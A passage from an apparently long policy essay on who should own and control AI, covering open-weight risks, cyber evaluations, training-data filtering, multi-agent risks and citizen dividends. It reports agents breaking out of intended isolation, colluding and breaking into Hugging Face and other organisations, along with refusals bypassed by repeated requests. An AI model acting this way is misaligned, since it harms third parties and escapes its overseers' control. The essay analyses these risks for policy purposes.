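| Any laboratory may publish, but only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which a member gives weight to the others' views before acting. Majority voting is one way to do this and works very well here. Giving every member a veto works much worse because it blocks most beneficial releases.

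The last row supports the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, which objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in all collective action. A sensible laboratory knows that if it is the only one willing to publish, it is probably too optimistic, so it demands stronger evidence. This reduces the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 11% without a vote or central authority, and hardly changes the chance of a good one.

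Another essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, draws on Bostrom and colleagues' own doubt that the principle of conformity would have worked well if people had followed it throughout history. Reformers and inventors have often acted against the opinion of their time. This is a good argument against requiring permission for everything, but a weaker one against requiring it for steps that nobody can reverse, because most of those reformers could have stopped, and others could have undone what they did.

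Self-restraint also depends on the motives of whoever holds the model. A company that gains customers by publishing, or a government that wants to hurt a rival's sales, has no reason to set itself a higher bar for release. The unilateralist's curse affects even altruists, so the risk would be higher in a group with mixed motives. The curse matters most for the few owners whose models are near the frontier. A tenth country that publishes a translation model much like nine already public adds little risk.

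### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is the most complete way to spread control, and a company can't undo it, though it can release a closed model's weights later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual misusers, but that motivated people can find another copy. The developer also can't see who is using the model or ban them.

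Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who run models as they find them, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. If one capable team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. An open model's safeguards therefore need to withstand the most skilled person who wants to remove them and share the result.

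Supporters of open weights can answer that closed models aren't secure either. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts can bypass safeguards about half the time. Criminals can also use search engines, textbooks and older models. A new release should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what already exists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. If an equally capable open model is already available, a health ministry that publishes its own version adds almost no risk.

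Judging each release by its marginal risk has its own flaw, because small increases add up. Suppose each developer compares its model with the previous one and finds it only 5% more dangerous. After twelve such releases, the danger has grown by about 80%, though no single release looked alarming. A fixed limit would avoid this, but developers would have to agree where to set it.

### What cyber tests found in 2026

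The most useful measurements concern hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence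 because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused a task but complied after they repeated the request a few times. A full attempt on the network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model.

AISI then tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, together with its American counterpart CAISI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

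| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Took over the whole network | Not reported | 1 attempt in 10 | Up to 7 attempts in 10 |
| Ran their own code on the target, out of 41 software flaws | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was thus well below the frontier, but it completed the whole attack once. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, though, the earlier failures might alert someone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately included for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody gives it a way in.

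Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but that won't stop criminals. The model's size is a better obstacle for now. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than a home computer's memory. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, although renting the necessary machines is easier than owning them.

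AISI treats the lag as a few months in which defenders who can use the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get something similar without safeguards. The lag is therefore a benefit of having few holders of frontier models, provided hospitals and small firms can make the repairs in that time. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months across capabilities in general, based on other organisations' data.

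### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If safeguards are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then trying to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on similar texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering didn't seem to harm their other abilities.

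This is one of the most encouraging results for open weights, but the test attack was small. By the usual rule, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would finish in less than nine hours, for roughly $17. An attacker's main obstacle would be collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text, which a state laboratory could probably do but most amateurs couldn't.

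Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with the question, so an attacker could provide the missing papers through retrieval. *Deep Ignorance* finds that disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful subjects partly makes up for this. But nobody yet knows reliably which texts produce which abilities. Hacking is especially hard to filter out because learning to write and repair software teaches a model much of what an attacker needs.

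OpenAI used some of these techniques for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. It is sensible for any developer to run this test before publishing a model, though the result would be more convincing if someone else ran it.

Filtering training data is an option mainly for communities that train models from scratch. But filtering the data for a shared public model such as Apertus could benefit everyone who builds on it, and a national library could do a good deal for safety by supporting such a model.

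### When many systems meet

Harm can also arise when no holder acts badly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways interactions between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, can go wrong. In miscoordination, the agents have compatible goals but fail to coordinate their actions. In conflict, they have different goals and damage each other. In collusion, they cooperate against the people they are supposed to serve, as when two pricing systems learn to keep prices high.

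Miscoordination is the risk most specific to locally trained AI. In an experiment, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned models on different countries' driving conventions and had them make way for an emergency vehicle. The specialised models failed to coordinate far more often than the general models they came from, even though each had learned the correct rule for its own roads. National grids, airlines and banks could have similar trouble if each ran an agent trained on local practice and those agents had to coordinate across borders.

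Speed makes such failures worse. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by several percent within minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. No single trader intended the crash. When there are many separate owners, finding out what happened can also take longer, because each has only its own logs.

Interacting agents can still cause failures under a single owner, because one company may run thousands of them. Single ownership can even increase the risk that agents collude, since copies of one model can easily predict each other. Separate owners who use truly different systems might stop a chain of errors, because a flaw in one system may be absent from the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on failures from interacting systems as particularly sparse, so it is hard to say which effect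 is larger. Common formats and tested procedures for handovers between systems would help in either case.

### Are a few holders safe holders?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The break-in makes it hard to take for granted that a few large, closely watched companies will be careful, as the case for concentration assumes. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*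 (2026).

The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Limiting control to a few holders doesn't by itself make AI safe. In the Hugging Face case, an outside organisation raised the alarm first, which supports having independent parties with the skill to notice problems. But the incidents don't show that more holders would be safer. If the best-funded laboratories can't reliably contain their agents, a small national project with the same capabilities would probably do no better, and the public might never hear about its failures. A company can also decide against releasing a model, as long as it hasn't already published the weights. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1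 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Spreading some powers and not others

A society can share some powers over a model widely, such as using and inspecting it, while restricting others, such as holding its weights. The table compares five designs that do this.

| Design | What spreads | What stays restricted | What people give up |
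|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with public oversight | Ordinary use, inspection, a say over the rules | Weights, the most dangerous capabilities | Private use, protection from a cut-off |
| Staged release | Everything, eventually | Early access | Months of use, and any second chance after publication |
| Filtered open weights | Weights without certain knowledge | The removed material | Some legitimate research |
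| Open model with withheld modules | Most of the model | The modules for dangerous subjects | A complete model of their own |
| Joint approval | The decision to allow a dangerous use | Action by any single party | Speed and independence |

A hosted model with public oversight is well suited to limiting harms that one person can cause. Anyone could use it for schoolwork or translation, several independent bodies could examine the weights, and only approved security researchers could use its strongest hacking abilities. But somebody has to approve those researchers, and a government can override the decision. The June 2026 order cut off the less restricted Mythos 5 even for the customers Anthropic had selected, so a foreign hospital's security team that relied on it would have lost access. To be useful to other countries, such a model needs hosts under more than one government.

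Staged release is already in use. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues would extend this into a general rule. A developer may publish a model in the green zone, which means the model would remain acceptably safe even after someone had stripped its safeguards. The developer should restrict or stage access to a model in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of one in the red zone. The rule is sensible, but it relies on developers to judge their own models, and delaying a release does little good if defenders don't use the extra time.

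Filtering and withheld modules let people keep the weights, so they still have a working model after a dispute. Researchers have tried separating dangerous abilities into removable modules, much as FlexOlmo separates owners' data, but only at small scale, according to Tse and colleagues. A community also gives up some independence with these methods, because someone else decides what is too dangerous for it. A university in Nigeria that studies Lassa fever, a disease found mainly in West Africa, might find that a committee in California or Beijing had removed the material it needed.

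Joint approval reduces the risk most directly. If three of five institutions must agree before anyone can use a dangerous capability, no single holder can cause the harm alone, and the risk falls from 41% to 0.9%. If each institution also wrongly refuses a legitimate request 10% of the time, a majority rule would block only 0.9% of such requests, while requiring all five to agree would block 41%. The arrangement works only while the weights can't be used without joint approval, because anyone with a leaked copy could act alone.

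These restrictions make sense only for models with dangerous capabilities, and most community projects give criminals none that they can't already get elsewhere. A Sámi speech recogniser doesn't need five signatures, although its owners may have their own reasons to keep it closed. A ministry that adapts a year-old open model to summarise patient records hardly adds to what attackers can do, provided it checks that fine-tuning hasn't weakened the model's refusals. The decision is harder for a state such as South Korea, if its frontier programme succeeds. Publishing the weights would give the model to every other government and to anyone who could rent enough chips, but keeping them secret would still add another target for thieves and another government with a powerful model of its own.

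## Whether ownership gives people more power

Supporters of national and community-owned AI expect it to empower people, but that claim is too vague to check. Four questions about an individual make it more precise:

- What can she do that she couldn't do before?
- What income or services can she claim, and could she enforce the claim?
- Which decisions can she help to change?
- What can she refuse, and can she leave without losing too much?

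A nation can do better on all four while some of its citizens do worse. Suppose a country of five million people switches its benefits office from an American model to a national one.

| | The nation | A cleaner who speaks a minority language |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Officials process claims twice as fast | The model misunderstands her when she applies by phone |
| Claims | The state saves $20 million a year in fees | She loses her housing benefit for three months |
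| Decisions | Parliament sets the model's rules | Nobody she can reach has the authority to correct the mistake |
| Refusal | No foreign order can stop the service | There is no other benefits office |

The Dutch tax authority used its own risk-scoring model to pick childcare-benefit claims for checks, and the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, though not all because of the model. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

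### From owning a model to having power

The argument that ownership empowers people needs four premises:

1. Owning a model lets a community control it.
2. Whoever exercises that control acts in the members' interests.
3. Members can do more with this model than with the others available to them.
4. Individuals get benefits that they can keep even if the people in charge change their minds.

Owning a model gives a community some independence from outside companies. The community keeps its copy if a vendor withdraws a service, but it may still depend on foreign chips or a foreign cloud company. People's power over their own government depends on elections, courts and a free press, which owning a model doesn't provide.

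The third holds mainly where commercial products are poor or missing, as they were for Māori speech recognition. Elsewhere, national models have mostly done worse than the leading commercial ones. If a school replaces a better foreign model with a national one, its students can do less than before, even though their country owns the model.

Of the arguments for shared ownership, the one about power gets the least attention. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence*, which proposes a citizens' fund for Britain, makes a good case that freedom includes not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power, and that a citizen with a stake in productive capital depends less on employers, markets or the state. But the argument is for a stake that she controls herself. If a ministry holds the stake for her and decides each year what to pay, she may depend on the state more than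 before.

### When institutions no longer need people

A more basic objection is that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. *Liberty by Design* asks how people will influence these institutions "when we are no longer the force powering them".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI without anyone planning to seize it. People keep economies and states roughly in line with their interests partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI gets cheaper and better, competition pushes each organisation to replace people with it. Wages fall, and strikes and tax revolts lose their force. People may still have the vote, but institutions have less reason to respect the result. These losses also reinforce each other, since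 companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that speed up the replacement.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the politics of an economy where AI does most of the work to the politics of oil states, where rulers can get rich without educated or contented citizens. Suppose a child's schooling costs the government $100,000 and raises the tax she later pays by $150,000. Even a selfish government gains $50,000 by teaching her. If AI does most of the work and her extra tax falls to $30,000, the government loses $70,000. It will then pay for her schooling only if voters can make it do so or if officials care about her.

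Much public money depends on work. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue.

National ownership could make this problem worse, because income from AI would go straight to the state, as oil royalties do. Private ownership doesn't solve it either, because the companies wouldn't need most people and the government would depend on the companies for its taxes. The objection shows that changing the owner isn't enough, but it isn't a reason to leave AI to a few firms.

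All this is still a forecast, and governments need most people's work for now. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. His explanations included low taxes, which weaken the demand for representation, and spending on security forces. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over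 their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, supporters of national AI have reason to worry that state ownership could do similar harm.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It already had elections, independent courts and a free press when companies found oil there in 1969. The state saves its oil income in a fund and aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year through the ordinary budget. Citizens benefit from public services but get no personal dividend. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay a lot of tax, so Norway doesn't show whether good institutions would survive if the state stopped needing its people.

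The four questions can have very different answers in the same country. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and get free health care, but the emir suspended parliament in 2024.

Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and it abolished its income tax in 1980. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment requires the legislature's approval each year. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill drafted in the U.S. Senate. That is about $9,000 less for a family of four. Alaskans' best protection is that the dividend is popular, so politicians who cut it risk losing votes.

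AI could be worse than oil in one respect. An oil state still needs teachers, drivers and police, while very capable AI might do much of their work. But unlike an oil field, an AI model can be copied and run at home. Many small countries may also have no AI windfall to fight over, because most of the profit will go to the foreign companies that supply their chips and models. Norway shares in those profits through its national fund, which is one of the largest public-market investors in Nvidia, according to The Innovator. That investment may well earn Norwegians more than their national language models ever will.

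### Guaranteed access to AI

One remedy is to give everyone AI as a right, like the free daily allowance in Mostaque's planned Intelligent Internet. He wants to avoid a future in which agency is "rented back to us" by subscription.

Having an AI would clearly help people do more. Someone without a doctor nearby could ask about her symptoms, and someone who can't read could have a letter explained. It would do less for people's incomes, because if everyone's AI can keep accounts, nobody will pay much for bookkeeping. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. Such tools would preserve people's bargaining power for as long as a person with AI does better than AI alone.

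Whoever supplies a personal AI can also use it to watch the user. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), Mostaque acknowledges that in some countries it would be "the optimal way to spy on you". He says people should be able to take their data and run the system at home. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) also calls for portable AI systems, and criticizes private ones for giving the people inside them "no exit and no voice". Portability makes it easier to leave a chatbot, but people who move their data to their own computers still have to deal with any AI the benefits office uses.

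### Mostaque's citizen-owned companies

Mostaque wants companies he calls national or state champions to supply the daily AI allowance. His account of who would own them has changed. In 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, he planned to value each company at a dollar and give all the equity to citizens. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, he told Liron Shapira that the equity would be "owned by every citizen in that state" and that the company would run like a utility.

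In the May 2026 interview, he said instead that local people would invest in the first round and multinationals in the second, before the company listed its shares. If citizens have to buy shares rather than receive them by right, people without savings may get none. He also asked in the interview why the companies shouldn't be "100% locally owned", which doesn't fit with selling shares to multinationals.

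Newborn children became part of the plan in July. According to the website's summary of *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren’t Going To Stop it* (2026), Mostaque proposed a British company valued at £1 and was exploring giving 1% of its equity each year to children born in the country. Presumably each year's newborns would share that 1%. With about 650,000 births a year, each child's stake would be worth about £154 if the company were worth £10 billion. If the company issued new shares for each year's newborns, it would dilute all existing stakes, and the percentage held by a child born in the first year would shrink by about a sixth by the age of 18.

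Valuing a company at £1 makes its shares cheap to give away, but they become valuable only if the company makes money. Mostaque expects these companies to do so by reselling other firms' AI services and helping local businesses use them. But in the May interview he predicted that the price of a given level of AI would fall a hundredfold within a year, and he told Shapira that AI businesses tend not to be profitable. A company that gives everyone free AI and resells a product that is rapidly getting cheaper may have little left for dividends.

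### What a dividend might be worth

The yearly dividend per person is

V × s × r / N

where V is the value of the companies, s the share that citizens own, r the percentage of that stake the fund pays out each year, and N the number of people.

The Senate bill would take half the equity of AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue, and would allow a payout of 5% of the fund's value. Assume that these companies are worth $10 trillion in total, that running the fund costs nothing, and that 340 million Americans receive the whole payout in cash:

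$10 trillion × 0.5 × 0.05 / 340 million ≈ $735 a year

The table compares this with other possible stakes, all with a 5% payout. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports estimates that AI companies would donate a stake of 1% to 5% under a voluntary plan from the Trump administration and OpenAI.

| Stake | Value of the companies | Citizens' share | People | Each gets per year |
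|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary donation, highest estimate | $10 trillion (assumed) | 5% | 340 million | $74 |
| Senate bill | $10 trillion (assumed) | 50% | 340 million | $735 |
| Mostaque's example of a giant OpenAI | $100 trillion | 10% | 340 million | $1,470 |
| Company in a small country (imagined) | $1 billion | 100% | 5 million | $10 |

Mostaque used his example to argue, correctly, that a stake in OpenAI would never be enough to live on. Under the Senate bill's terms, AI companies would have to be worth about $204 trillion to pay every American $15,000 a year, roughly the poverty line for someone living alone. But Mostaque's alternative would probably pay less, because a small country's AI company would be worth so little.

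Even $735 may be too high, since fast-growing companies often pay no dividends and the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares. Congress would also decide how to split the money between cash payments and services such as health care and housing, so no individual could enforce a claim to a particular sum. Scott Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that all the current proposals leave the equity with the government.

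The bill would also pay only Americans, which fits poorly with the argument for it. Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI's wealth must benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Under the bill, a Kenyan novelist whose books helped to train a model would get nothing.

Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* describes a broader scheme in which every new company puts 10% of its founding shares into a public fund. Founders would have little reason to resist, because the shares are worth nothing at that stage. Over the last 30 years, such a fund would have grown to more than $9 trillion in the United States, or about $26,000 per person. It would also spread the risk beyond AI companies, but a fund started today would take decades to grow.

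Giving people shares they can sell can leave a few people in control. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up controlling the companies. Mostaque's plan to list shares could have the same result. A dividend right that nobody can sell, as in Alaska, is safer, although its owner can't turn it into a lump sum in an emergency.

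Community dividends can still improve members' lives when they are large enough. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, shares casino profits among its members. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households gave their children about one more year of education by the age of 21. It also reduced minor crime among 16- and 17-year-olds by 22%. Unlike the casino, few community AI projects make enough profit to share.

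### Votes that owners have to obey

Under the Senate bill, a seven-member commission would cast the votes attached to the public's shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would publish their votes every quarter. With half of the equity, they could put many directors on company boards. This would give the public's representatives real power, but ordinary Americans would have very little because they couldn't elect or instruct the commissioners.

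Mostaque would have AI "handle governance and hear everyone" in his companies, but his own recent writing is a good argument against relying on that. *The Last Republic* (Mostaque, 2026) describes politics as a contest over who writes a community's rules. Intelligent Internet's *Common Wealth*, a summary of his papers, warns of a "benevolent sovereign", a system that governs better than people could and thereby leaves them unable to write the rules. If AI counted and weighed citizens' views and carried out the result, citizens would have no way to overrule it.

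A vote is enforceable only if a court can order the company to comply and people outside the company can carry out the order. Citizens also have more power if the government needs their money. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003) proposed that Nigeria pay its oil income directly to citizens, so that the government would have to tax it back. An AI fund could do the same. Citizens would then see how much the government was taking and have more reason to ask what it did with the money.

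A government that no longer needed workers could stop the payments. Citizens would therefore have to win a right to them, preferably in a constitution, while they can still put pressure on the government by striking or withholding taxes.

### What community projects have measured

Community AI projects have mostly published figures for their outputs, such as hours of recordings, error rates and downloads. These figures don't measure whether anyone is better off.

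| Project | What it has measured or reported | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media's speech recognition | Recordings, error rates | Whether people speak or understand more Māori |
| Norway's newspaper agreement | 45 million kroner a year for rightsholders | How much reaches individual writers, how readers benefit |
| Apertus | Downloads, at least 70 outside deployments | Time saved, better decisions or services |
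| TRANSFER Data Trust | Quarterly votes by its members | Whether the votes have raised artists' incomes |

Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays people to record speech and do other data work, provides better evidence about pay. In 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that it paid about $5 an hour, nearly twenty times the minimum wage, and passed on royalties when it resold the data. At that rate, a worker would earn in two hours what each citizen of the imagined small country would get in dividends in a year. She wouldn't own a model, but she could spend the money however she liked.

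There is also some evidence that Te Hiku gave Māori as a group more control over their language data by refusing to sell its recordings and delaying a faulty model. However, the station made these decisions, not the individual speakers.

A project could measure the effect on people fairly cheaply. Te Hiku, for example, could offer a new tool to twenty schools and randomly choose ten to get it first. After a year, it could compare how much Māori the pupils in each group speak outside class. It could also publish how much it has paid contributors, how many complaints they have made, and how many of those complaints led to changes.
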